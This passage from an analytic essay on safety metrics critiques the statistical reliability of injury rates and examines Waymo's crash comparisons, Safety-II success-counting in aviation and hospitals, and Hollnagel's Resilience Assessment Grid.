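Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, which the Construction Safety Research Alliance first issued in November 2020, examined whether the figure can bear this use. Ten construction companies gave them monthly counts of recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. The researchers treated each hour of work as a trial with a very small chance of injury, which allowed them to calculate how far chance alone could move the rate. For a company with a TRIR of 1.0,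 the results are:

| Hours worked | Full-time workers for a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 100 | 0.18 to 5.66 |
| 1 million | 500 | 0.43 to 2.34 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| 50 million | 25,000 | 0.88 to 1.13 |

The company would need about 300 million hours of work to justify reporting its rate to even one decimal place. In one of the paper's invented examples, a firm with seven injuries in 980,000 hours (a TRIR of 1.4) looks nearly twice as dangerous as one with 24 in 6 million (0.8). If the two firms were equally safe, the smaller one would still have at least seven of the 31 injuries about 13 per cent of the time. The difference in rates therefore gives a client very little reason to choose the larger firm.

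The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each company's history and tested how well it forecast later rates. They report that TRIR is 96 to 98 per cent random, and explain that the best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 per cent of trials. Reasonable forecasts required at least 100 months of data. The paper uses the same percentage for how often the model misses the observed rate and for the share of variation due to chance, which are different quantities. A forecast of 18 degrees is a miss if the temperature turns out to be 19, but the miss does not show that the weather is random.

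There is also something wrong with the paper's total of 3.26 trillion working hours. Ten companies would need about 109 million full-time workers between them, roughly two-thirds of the American workforce, to reach that total in 15 years. A figure of 3.26 billion would be plausible, but both published versions have "trillion". The intervals in the table do not depend on the total, since anyone can recalculate them from the formula.

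The study's best-known result does depend on the data. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between a company's TRIR and its deaths, and concluded that recordable injuries and deaths have different causes. The paper does not give the number of deaths. If the true total was 3.26 billion hours, and the companies had the death rate typical of American construction, about ten a year per 100,000 workers, there were about 160 deaths in 1,800 company-months. Most company-months would have had none. With so few deaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate association, so its result is better evidence against using TRIR to predict deaths than for the claim that the causes differ.

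The claim that comparisons are invalid in nearly every practical circumstance also goes too far. By the paper's own figures, for companies with 50 million hours, the interval for a TRIR of 1.0 ends at 1.13, and the interval for a TRIR of 1.5 starts at 1.36. The intervals don't overlap, so two such companies do have different injury rates. The warning is fair for a firm with 500 workers, though, and most firms are smaller.

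### When reports fall and injuries do not

Longer records reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct for injuries that nobody reports. Suppose that a factory has 200 injuries every year and its staff report 90 per cent of them. If managers start paying a bonus for low injury figures and the share reported falls to 45 per cent, the count drops from 180 to 90. Ten years of data at the lower rate would give a precise estimate of reported injuries but would still miss more than half of the injuries that occurred.

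Britain's official injury figures show how much reporting rules matter. In *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs for addressing serious injuries* (2019), Cooper traced the injuries that employers reported to the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, from 1986 to 2018. Reported minor injuries, which kept someone off work for a few days, fell by 66 per cent from 1989/90. But in 2012 the regulator raised the reporting threshold from more than three days off work to more than seven, and reports fell by 29,000 over the next year. Cooper adds that companies had understated the severity of a quarter of the injuries they reported as minor.

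BCSP Shift's *Does OSHA's Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation of U.S. Company Injury and Illness Metrics?* cites a 2017 evaluation of US employers' record-keeping, according to which up to 66 per cent of injury reporting could be in error. That is an upper figure, given second-hand, but even half that error would matter more than the differences in injury counts for which companies reward their managers.

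Counting minor events can help when serious accidents are too rare to give stable rates, but the more common events are often the least reliably reported. Staff can keep quiet about a cut finger or a near miss much more easily than a company can hide a death. A manager can partly check for under-reporting by comparing the factory's records with insurance claims or visits to the local hospital. Without such a check, a fall in minor injuries while serious ones stay steady is reason to suspect that staff are reporting less.

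### Deepwater Horizon and the wrong kind of harm

Companies that use minor injuries to judge the risk of disaster often rely, knowingly or not, on Heinrich's triangle, in which every major injury corresponds to 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. If these ratios were fixed and minor and major injuries had the same causes, a company that halved its minor injuries would also halve its deaths.

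The British figures do not fit this. Cooper found that serious injuries and deaths stayed at about 24,000 a year while minor injuries fell, so the number of serious cases for each minor one rose from 0.13 in 1986/87 to 0.35 in 2017/18. The new reporting threshold exaggerates the rise because it excluded many minor injuries. Cooper also had to use counts instead of rates, because the employment statistics changed during the period. Several million more people were working by the end, so each worker's risk of serious injury fell somewhat, but much less than the reported risk of minor injury.

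On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. That evening, oil and gas burst out of the well and exploded, killing 11 people. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, found that the two companies had focused too much on personal injuries and too little on major hazards. Their agreement on how to combine their safety rules covered six matters of personal safety, such as the height at which workers needed protection against falls, but did not cover loss of control of the well.

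The seven-year record was probably quite good evidence about falls and crushed hands, because the crew worked a great many hours among ladders and heavy pipes. For blowouts, the relevant exposure is the number of wells, which makes the record much shorter. If a rig has drilled 30 wells without a blowout, the rule of three excludes only a risk above about one in ten per well, and nobody would accept a risk that high.

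Deepwater Horizon shows that a rig with a low rate of minor injuries can still be in serious danger of a blowout. This one disaster does not prove that low injury rates are a bad sign, since many rigs with low rates never have a blowout, and nobody writes reports about them. The remedy is to count events closer to a blowout, such as unexpected flows of gas into the well, as well as injuries. Leveson would go further and ask whether the controls on the well were adequate before anyone drilled it.

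### Driverless cars and the benefit of mileage

Road traffic is a good test of the opposing view, that counts can measure safety if there is enough exposure. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year and have millions of crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. At the time, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale.

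Companies put driverless cars on the road without waiting for this proof. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in 2020 and has collected most of its evidence while carrying passengers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed analysis, covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in crashes between vehicles at junctions.

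Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June 2026. The human figures come from police reports and mileage for ordinary streets in the same areas, with extra weight for the districts where Waymo drives most. Working back from the company's percentages gives roughly these counts:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
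| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The reduction in injuries of any kind was clear after only 7.1 million miles, when Waymo's researchers put it at 80 per cent. A clear result for serious injuries took much longer, but chance can no longer explain the difference. Although there were only three crashes, a 95 per cent interval puts the true reduction between about 85 and 99 per cent, if the human rate is correct.

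In some individual cities, serious crashes are still too rare for a count of zero to be strong evidence of safety. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver covering its miles in Atlanta up to March would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and that Waymo had none. Typical drivers would also have had none about 30 per cent of the time. By June the expected number had risen to 1.9, but the chance of typical drivers having no such crash was still 15 per cent. In Austin, where 3.6 crashes were expected and Waymo had none, the chance was about 3 per cent. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, where ten were expected. The chance there was less than one in 10,000, so of the three records only this one is strong evidence on its own.

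### Checks on the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result, so an independent study is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published one in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in four cities. Waymo has to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

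IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in driverless operation, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 per cent. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own result. In Austin, the overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was relatively small.

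Human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes, which makes them look safer than they are. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

Empty cars are a harder problem, because a taxi on its way to collect someone has no passenger to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the crashes of several driverless fleets with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless cars' crashes and 66 per cent of the human drivers', but the driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when the car had a passenger. Empty cars thus accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. The occupied cars had only 80 crashes, and their trips may have differed from the empty ones in route and time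 of day, but the effect is still too large to ignore. It can hardly explain why Waymo's crashes with injured pedestrians were 93 per cent below the human rate, because an empty car injures a pedestrian as badly as an occupied one.

The results also apply only to the roads where the cars drove. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and that freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The results do not cover other companies either. The IIHS researchers identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and ten involving Zoox, but neither company published its driverless mileage. This is an example of the missing denominator that Hollnagel complains about, and regulators could supply it by requiring companies to report their miles.

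Engineers can also use detailed counts to decide where to look, although the EUROCONTROL paper argues that a focus on the lack of safety does not show which direction to take. In Waymo's figures, an airbag deployed in about 80 crashes. In 34 of these, one vehicle ran into the back of another, only 41 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40 per cent less often. An engineer would sensibly start with how the cars brake and how visible they are from behind, though the counts alone cannot show whether either is at fault.

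### Why deaths remain unsettled

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but they assumed no deaths. The company groups deaths with serious injuries, and its figures imply three crashes in the combined category. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even if none of Waymo's three crashes was fatal, the fleet is just short of the 95 per cent standard. If one was fatal, the fleet's record is compatible with a death rate about 1.6 times the human one. The national rate is also a rough guide, since it includes freeways and country roads.

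The time needed depends on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. If they cause a tenth as many deaths per mile, the test that worked for 25 million flights would take about 460 million miles and allow one death. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, the fleet would reach that total in less than a year. If the cars only halve the death rate, the test would take about 1.8 billion miles, which would require more than seven more years at the same pace. Waymo is expanding, so it may need less time, but each major change to the software or the roads makes the older miles weaker evidence about the cars now in service.

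## Whether counting and studying what goes well measures safety

Accidents are too rare to show whether most airlines are getting safer, but successful flights are plentiful, so it is tempting to count those instead, as Hollnagel's third formula does. But a count of successes, like a count of non-accidents, adds no information. If every operation either succeeds or fails, the number of successes S is simply the total N minus the number of failures F:

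S = N − F

Hollnagel's sum also responds to the wrong changes, as an imaginary group of airlines shows:

| | Flights | Accidents | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 2 | 999,998 |
| Traffic doubles, accident rate stays the same | 2,000,000 | 4 | 1,999,996 |
| Traffic stays the same, accident rate halves | 1,000,000 | 1 | 999,999 |

If airlines make a million flights and two end in accidents, 999,998 flights succeed. If safety is measured by the number of successes, doubling the traffic at the same accident rate would double the measure, although each flight would be as risky as before. Halving the accident rate without adding flights would add only one success, so the measure would barely rise.

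Dividing the number of successes by N removes the effect of growth, but the result, S/N, is just one minus the accident rate, F/N. The count of successes is also no more precise than the count of accidents, because if luck changes the number of accidents by two, it changes the number of successes by two as well. Counting successes therefore won't help an analyst who cannot tell from the accident count whether accidents have really become rarer.

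Counting successes becomes more useful when people record more than two kinds of result. An airline that records every flight on which the crew had to deal with a fault has a figure it could not have calculated from N and F.

### How often pilots keep flights safe

NASA researchers have used a figure of this kind to estimate how much pilots contribute to safety. Holbrook (2021), in *Exploring methods to collect and analyze data on human contributions to aviation safety*, calculated that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributes. The estimate combines three published figures. The world's jets made 244 million departures from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents that destroyed an aircraft or killed someone. Earlier studies implicated human error in up to 80 per cent of accidents. Audits by observers in the cockpit suggest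 that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights. Barshi (2025), in *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, sets out the resulting table:

| | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to people | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Not attributed to people | 195,199,690 | 78 |

Dividing 48,799,922 by 310 gives about 157,000. This ratio is mostly the inverse of the accident rate. Because 20 per cent is a quarter of 80 per cent, the ratio is always about a quarter of the number of safe flights per accident. It would have halved if accidents had been twice as common and pilots had dealt with just as many malfunctions.

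Barshi prefers a larger figure, reasoning that human limitations lie behind every accident and human capabilities behind every successful flight. Dividing non-accidents by accidents gives 628,865. This is just the number of flights per accident minus one, so it contains no information about pilots.

The original estimate also counts every malfunction that pilots handled, however minor, but only those pilot errors that ended in an accident. To work out how many accidents the pilots prevented, one would need to know what share of those malfunctions would have caused an accident if nobody had intervened. If the share was one in 1,000, pilots prevented about 157 accidents for each one they contributed to, but if it was one in 100,000, they prevented fewer than two.

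NASA's team repeated the 157,000 figure, which it fairly described as a "thought exercise", in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for the magazine of ALPA, an American pilots' union. The union has a stake in the matter, since it used the same article to argue against flying with fewer pilots.

The estimate does expose a mistake in the opposite argument. In 2016 Uber, which was planning a flying taxi service, noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that full autonomy would lead to the safest operation. But the share of accidents that involve human error does not show how many accidents there would be without people. Working that out also requires knowing what pilots do on flights that end well.

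### What Hollnagel's better answer needs

Hollnagel has a better answer than adding up acceptable outcomes. In his 2017 keynote slides, he writes that people must first understand how and why everyday clinical work goes right, and can then base "practical and meaningful measurements" on that understanding. On a surgical ward, for example, managers might learn that nurses label blood tubes at the desk because the light is better there. They could then improve the light at the bedside and record how many tubes nurses label beside the patient. This figure could change within weeks, and nobody could calculate it from the numbers of transfusions and mix-ups.

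A measure like this provides information about harm only if successes and failures come from the same processes. Hollnagel believes they do, because people adjust their work to the conditions in both cases. If he is right, a hospital can learn how to prevent harm by studying days when none occurs. If harm has different causes, the hospital may understand its successes very well and still miss what is about to injure a patient.

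Arrivals at American airports fit Hollnagel's view. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, describe an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 airports. Published procedures set the route and heights for descending aircraft. Only 12.4 per cent of flights stayed within a mile of the route and 300 feet of the published heights throughout the descent. If investigators found such a deviation before a crash, it would be something that also happens on nearly nine flights in ten. The analysis did not establish why the crews deviated, though some may have been avoiding storms.

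Leveson's case of the nurse who left out a medicine before an operation is more complete because it includes the failure. Someone who had studied the earlier operations, in which the same omission did no harm, could have discovered the habit before it hurt anyone.

The premise that success and failure have the same causes can be false when a part is faulty. *When Things Go Right* (Boettcher, Aranda and colleagues, 2024) quotes an emergency worker whose patient had dangerously low blood sugar during a power cut. The machine that dispensed medicines had stopped working, possibly because someone had plugged it into the wrong socket. A nurse went to another area, overrode the machine there and got the glucose. The machine's loss of power created the danger, and the nurse overcame it by knowing where else to go. Studying how nurses fetch glucose on ordinary days would not have revealed the problem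 with the socket. The hospital could also remove the cause of this failure, by moving the plug, without making it harder for nurses to improvise.

Hollnagel could reply that plugging in a machine is also everyday work, and that whoever chose the socket may have had a good reason. But he accepts that machines either work or fail, and once one has failed, repairing it is often the most useful remedy. NASA's estimate of 157,000 interventions also depends on distinguishing the source of danger from the source of success, because it counts flights on which part of the aircraft malfunctioned and the pilots put things right.

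### Why successes need a comparison

Even where successes and failures share their causes, a good result does not show that the behaviour before it was good. Holbrook and colleagues warn that crews can complete a flight despite taking risks, especially in a system that gives them many chances to recover. They want researchers to distinguish behaviour that supports safe work from behaviour that merely comes before a good outcome. In the emergency department survey, one worker let a patient go outside to smoke because the patient would otherwise have refused tests for a stroke. This may have been the right decision, but it could have gone badly, and the survey did not record the outcome.

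Holbrook and colleagues at NASA open their case for studying success with a story from the Second World War. Allied analysts had mapped the bullet holes on returning aircraft and planned to add armour where there were the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to protect the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. The NASA team takes this as a reason to study the flights that safety analysts ignore. But the analysts in the story went wrong by studying only successes, so it supports comparing successes with failures.

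Khattabi, Ros and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare*, propose a way to obtain part of that comparison. When hospital investigators find that someone departed from a policy before a patient was harmed, they often recommend more training. Khattabi and colleagues want them first to check how common the departure is, using electronic patient records and other routine data, an approach they call "prevalence-indexed analysis". In their illustration, a nurse skips a second check and gives the wrong medicine, and the records show no second check for 40 per cent of high-risk doses. Skipping the check is then normal practice on the ward, so the investigators should ask whether staff can follow the rule as written.

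This would supply part of the denominator that Hollnagel finds missing, since the hospital would know how often staff skip the check as well as how often a patient gets the wrong medicine. Knowing that a practice is common does not settle whether it is safe, however. Suppose that staff gave 10,000 high-risk doses and made ten serious errors:

| | Doses | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
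| Second check recorded | 6,000 | 2 | 1 in 3,000 |
| No second check recorded | 4,000 | 8 | 1 in 500 |

Here skipping the check is normal, and errors are six times as common when nurses skip it. If the check made no difference, eight or more of the ten errors would fall among the unchecked doses only about 1 per cent of the time. Because the hospital also has figures for the other 9,990 doses, ten errors are enough to raise a serious suspicion that skipping the check is dangerous. The hospital would still have to consider whether nurses skip it mainly when the ward is busy, because the rush might then cause both the omission and the error.

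Khattabi and colleagues acknowledge that records show what staff wrote down, which may differ from what they did. A nurse may have made the second check without recording it, or copied yesterday's entry without doing the check. They recommend comparing the records with direct observation and with accounts from staff and patients. Their July 2026 article is a proposal with invented figures, so whether hospital records are good enough for this purpose is still unknown.

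### Observers in the cockpit

The most detailed airline programme relies mainly on direct observation. American Airlines set up its Learning and Improvement Team in 2018 to record what pilots do well on ordinary flights. *Charting a New Approach* (2021) describes 100 flights that the team's observers watched from the cockpit over ten months. They recorded 2,052 instances of 27 kinds of useful behaviour, which they grouped under learning, planning, adapting and coordinating. Coordinating accounted for nearly half of the instances and learning for only 7 per cent, although the team points out that an observer can seldom see a pilot learn.

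In 58 per cent of instances, the observers saw no outside pressure, such as bad weather or an air traffic control request, that might have prompted the behaviour. Pilots were often preparing for trouble before it arose. A conventional audit, which starts from threats and errors, could easily miss this. The observers also recorded fewer of these behaviours when the first officer was flying and the captain was monitoring than when they swapped roles. First officers who were flying seldom asked the captain for input, and the airline is considering what this means for training. Counting accidents or uneventful flights would not have revealed either finding.

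The total of 2,052 is much less informative. It grew from 1,556 mainly because the team split long descriptions into several behaviours. Hollnagel's non-accidents have the same problem, since the total depends on the unit someone chooses. In an early exercise, four observers coded the same two written reports, and all four agreed on the behaviour for only 27 per cent of entries and on the phase of flight for only 52 per cent. The team has since written a codebook with examples, and new observers needed corrections to only about 15 per cent of their entries.

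A higher count does not necessarily mean a safer crew either. Pilots have more occasions to adapt on a flight with storms and a late change of runway than on a simple flight in good weather. The airline would need to compare crews who faced similar conditions and check whether those who showed more of the behaviours also had fewer dangerous events.

For NASA's 2019 study, researchers interviewed 21 pilots from a major airline to learn about reasoning that an observer cannot see. They asked the pilots to describe something unexpected that had happened during routine work, and drew 17 strategies from the answers, such as preparing an alternative plan and watching for signs that a colleague is overloaded. Some pilots described radioing other crews after hitting a bird, which didn't help their own flight but warned the aircraft behind. The researchers did not ask how often such things happen,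 so the interviews give no rates. They also found in flight recordings that some crews had slowed down or descended more gently in time to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet. An airline could count these corrections automatically, but it would still have to ask the pilots why they made them.

Incident reports can also contain successes. *Assessing Resilience Human Variability Within Aviation Safety* (2024), by the American research organisation MITRE, examined 1,700 reports of runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. It also examined a near-collision at Austin in February 2023, when quick action by the arriving plane's crew helped avert a disaster. By 2019, NASA was receiving nearly 2,000 voluntary safety reports a week, far more than a small team could read closely. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*,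 a later NASA project, uses large language models to search such reports for helpful actions. But pilots usually write these reports because something has gone wrong, so even a perfect search would reveal little about how often the same actions occur on ordinary flights.

### Learning from success in hospitals

Hospitals have gone further than airlines by testing whether attention to success changes what staff do. Learning from Excellence began in 2014 in the intensive care unit at Birmingham Children's Hospital in England. Staff use an online form to report good work by a colleague, who usually receives the report within a day. The organisers follow up some reports with an interview about what made the success possible.

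Jones, Isaac and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship*, tested the method on the use of antibiotics and similar drugs. Unnecessary use encourages resistant infections, but withholding treatment from a child with sepsis can be fatal. From July to December 2017, the project team sent 554 favourable reports to staff who had prescribed well or started treatment promptly, and held 76 interviews. They compared drug use with the same months of 2016:

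| Measure | Before | During or after |
|---|---|---|
| Doses per patient per day | 2.15 | 2.01 |
| Doses of meropenem, a broad-spectrum antibiotic | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Prescriptions that met the "gold standard" | 46% | 73% |
| Written confirmation of a daily review | 36% | 66% |
| Time of the decision to treat recorded | 47% | 47% |

The unit's total drug use fell by 6.5 per cent with no measurable change in hospital-acquired infections, which is encouraging. Prescribing also improved a lot, possibly because only about 30 people prescribed and each received a good deal of feedback. Feedback had no effect on the recording of decision times, which involved about 300 people.

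The evidence is still limited. The study covered one unit and had no comparison group, and staff may have prescribed more carefully because they knew colleagues were watching. The daily reviews improved although nobody had targeted them, which suggests that something besides the praise affected the results. Jones and colleagues list most of these limits.

The project also supports positive feedback more than it supports Hollnagel's theory. The team decided in advance what a good prescription looked like and praised staff who wrote one. That encourages people to conform to a standard, whereas Hollnagel stresses the value of departing from one when conditions require it. The interviews are closer to his approach, because the team used them to collect ideas for improving the work.

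*What factors in the workplace enable success in antimicrobial stewardship* (2024) analyses interviews with 71 staff in the unit who had done this work well. It identifies six themes, including good leadership, staff who feel safe to speak up, and tools within easy reach. These are plausible causes of success, but the researchers interviewed only people who had succeeded. If those who prescribed badly had equally good leaders and tools, the themes would not explain why some staff did better than others. Hollnagel criticises investigators who study only accidents for the same reason.

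The emergency department study is broader but relies entirely on what staff reported. Boettcher and colleagues surveyed workers in a 55-bed department in Wisconsin that treats about 76,000 patients a year. The 84 people who replied gave 127 descriptions of keeping a patient safe. The largest group, 38 descriptions, was about recognizing possible harm early. In one example, a doctor announced a procedure on the left side of a patient's chest but was preparing the right side, and a colleague at the back of the room intervened.

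A conventional safety department would call many of these successes near misses. In one, a doctor checked a bottle of local anaesthetic and found that it contained a drug for putting patients to sleep. A hospital could collect such cases through its existing reporting system if staff thought them worth reporting. Of the 41 staff who answered the survey question about policies, 30 said that policies matched their daily work most of the time or almost always, so the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done may be smaller there than one would expect from Hollnagel's theory. However, about half of the respondents skipped that question, and people who had bent a rule with bad results had little reason to report it.

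### Whether patients and passengers are safer

None of these programmes has shown that it reduces injuries or deaths. The Birmingham project comes closest, since using antibiotics less should slow the spread of resistance, but it did not measure resistance or show that fewer children came to harm. The airline and emergency department studies described behaviour but did not test its effect on accidents or patients.

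Verhagen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Safety-II, found few examples of anyone using it to develop an intervention and then testing whether the intervention worked. Researchers who use FRAM often struggle to show that care improved, partly because the method gives little guidance on what to do after describing how the work varies. Hollnagel advises people to "dampen" variation, but Verhagen and colleagues point out that the familiar way to do this is to constrain what people do, which he criticises.

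They also think this would be hard to do in practice, because hospitals already struggle to investigate all their adverse events and everyday work would add a practically endless supply of cases. They propose letting incidents determine which everyday work to study. For instance, if mistakes with infusions have harmed patients, investigators can look at how staff normally set up infusions and ask what was ordinary about the case that went wrong. Surgeons who meet to discuss deaths and complications could also discuss similar patients who recovered as expected. This would provide the comparison that the interviews with successful staff in Birmingham lacked.

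Rae and colleagues think the lack of tests is a problem throughout safety science. They borrow a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme makes progress when it predicts something new and some of its predictions turn out to be true. They find that, by this standard, Safety-II has stagnated, as have Leveson's STAMP and the behaviour-based safety that Cooper favours. In each case, companies adopted an interesting idea before anyone had tested it, and researchers then elaborated on it. In their manifesto, they ask researchers to describe current work before recommending changes, to observe it directly, and not to rely on people's own reports of anything that can be counted. American Airlines' observers meet these conditions better than the emergency department survey does. But Rae and colleagues also ask researchers to understand a thing before they measure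 it, and the airline began counting behaviours before its observers had settled what those behaviours were.

How to judge the results is less clear. Verhagen and colleagues find it paradoxical to evaluate Safety-II by adverse events, and suggest assessing whether an organisation has improved abilities such as learning and responding. Rae and colleagues doubt that researchers can directly test whether most practices improve safety, because there is no reliable measure of how likely an accident is. They would test a smaller claim, such as whether a manager's behaviour improves what workers know about a hazard.

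Their caution makes sense for a single airline, which might wait centuries for enough crashes to judge a programme, but it is too pessimistic for hospitals. If one patient in ten suffers some harm, a trial with about 3,200 patients in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 8 per cent. Researchers would need more patients if they assigned whole wards to the programme, because patients on the same ward share staff and routines, but a few large hospitals could still admit enough within a year. Using harm as the test is not paradoxical either, since Hollnagel himself expects Safety-II to reduce unwanted outcomes.

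## Measuring an organisation's capacities instead of its outcomes

An airline may go years without an accident, but its mechanics look for faults and its dispatchers watch the weather every day. Hollnagel proposes to assess how well an organisation does such things. Managers can use his method, the Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG), however few accidents they have. It assesses the organisation's present condition, much like checking whether Reason's egg is inside the bowl or on top of it. But the rating measures safety only if it is related to how likely people are to get hurt.

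### Four potentials and the questions about them

Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation*, describes resilience as something an organisation does rather than something it has. He concludes that no single measurement can represent it, and would have analysts assess each of the four potentials, which he then called abilities:

| Potential | What the organisation can do | One of Hollnagel's questions, reworded |
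|---|---|---|
| Respond | Deal with disturbances and opportunities in time | How fast can it respond, and for how long? |
| Monitor | Notice changes that could soon affect its work | How does it establish that its indicators are valid? |
| Learn | Change its behaviour because of experience | Does it consider successes as well as failures? |
| Anticipate | Prepare for developments beyond current operations | How many years ahead does it look? |

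Every organisation needs some of each capacity, but Hollnagel doesn't prescribe a balance between them. A fire brigade depends more on responding than on anticipating, while a sales organisation may need both equally. He thinks nearly all organisations put some effort into responding, but very few put serious effort into anticipating.

The generic grid has 64 questions on 39 topics. *Safety-II in Practice* warns readers not to use the questions unchanged, and *Using the resilience assessment grid to analyse and improve*, a chapter about hospitals, calls the original questions "high level and abstract". Patriarca (2021), in *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management*, describes how to adapt them. Analysts decide which part of the organisation to study, then choose and reword questions with people who know the work. Staff rate the answers, and the analysts combine the ratings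 in a chart.

### The emergency department at St Paul's

Hollnagel's 2017 keynote slides include six statements written for the emergency department at St Paul's, a hospital in Vancouver. They mostly concern the potential to respond. He gives no ratings, so the figures below are invented averages of the same ten staff's answers on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree).

| Statement, shortened | January | July |
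|---|---|---|
| We have a list of events for which we prepare and practise action plans | 4 | 4 |
| We revise the list and the plans systematically | 2 | 4 |
| We follow set thresholds, actions and stopping rules when demand rises | 3 | 3 |
| We work well together and with other departments | 4 | 4 |
| The hospital gives us the support and resources to meet demand | 2 | 2 |
| We link our own adaptations to changes in the wider health system | 3 | 3 |

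The third statement might refer to a rule that the department calls in two extra nurses when 20 patients are waiting for a bed, and sends the nurses home when fewer than 10 patients are waiting. Staff who disagree with the statement can say whether the threshold is too high or the nurses never come.

Hollnagel wants questions to be specific to the organisation, diagnostic and formative. A diagnostic question addresses a detail worth assessing, and managers can use the answer to a formative one to decide what to do. The second statement meets these standards well. After the low rating in January, a manager could put someone in charge of revising the plans, and the July rating suggests that this worked. The fourth is less useful because it covers both teamwork inside the department and cooperation with everyone outside it. If the rating fell to 2, the manager would still have to find out which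 had got worse.

### From answers to a chart

Hollnagel's 2010 version has six possible ratings, from "excellent" to "missing". He tells raters to describe how the organisation typically works, not to score its recent accidents. Analysts usually plot the ratings on a radar chart, with one axis for each question running out from the centre. They join the marks, so a low rating appears as a dent in the outline.

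*Measurement of resilience potential* (Chuang, Ou and colleagues, 2020), which Hollnagel co-authored, adapted the grid for emergency departments in Taiwan. The research team reduced it to 38 questions on 32 topics, which still took about two hours to answer. They could not agree on what "excellent" or "deficient" meant, so they replaced the five verbal ratings with four numbered levels and described what staff do at each level. For example, a department scores 4 if it periodically checks the resources in its emergency plan, 2 if it changes them only after something has happened, and 1 if it never does. Raters can apply these descriptions more consistently than words like "excellent" or "deficient".

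The team then turned each chart into a percentage, by dividing the area inside the outline by the largest possible area. The angles cancel out. If a potential has k topics with scores s₁ to sₖ, each out of 4, the result is:

Score = (s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + … + sₖs₁) ÷ 16k

At the hospital where the team tried this, the emergency department scored 86 per cent for learning, 62 for responding, 56 for anticipating and 34 for monitoring. The team plotted these scores on another chart and calculated its area in the same way, which gave an overall score of 33 per cent. The overall score is lower than all four because the formula multiplies neighbouring scores. A department with 2 out of 4 on every question would get 25 per cent for each potential and about 6 per cent overall.

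Because the formula multiplies neighbouring scores, the result also depends on the order of the topics. The hospital's seven monitoring scores, in the order the paper lists them, were 4, 4, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. For that order the formula gives 45 per cent, but the published figure is 34. The team may have plotted the scores in another order or left out one triangle. The same seven scores can give results from 34 to 46 per cent, depending on their order.

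Chuang and colleagues know that the order matters and advise hospitals to keep it fixed. They also write that chief executives may like an overall score because it makes the world look simple, "but it is a dangerous illusion". A manager who learns only that the department scored 33 per cent does not know what to change. The individual answers are more useful because they show that the department scored only 1 for how often it took measurements.

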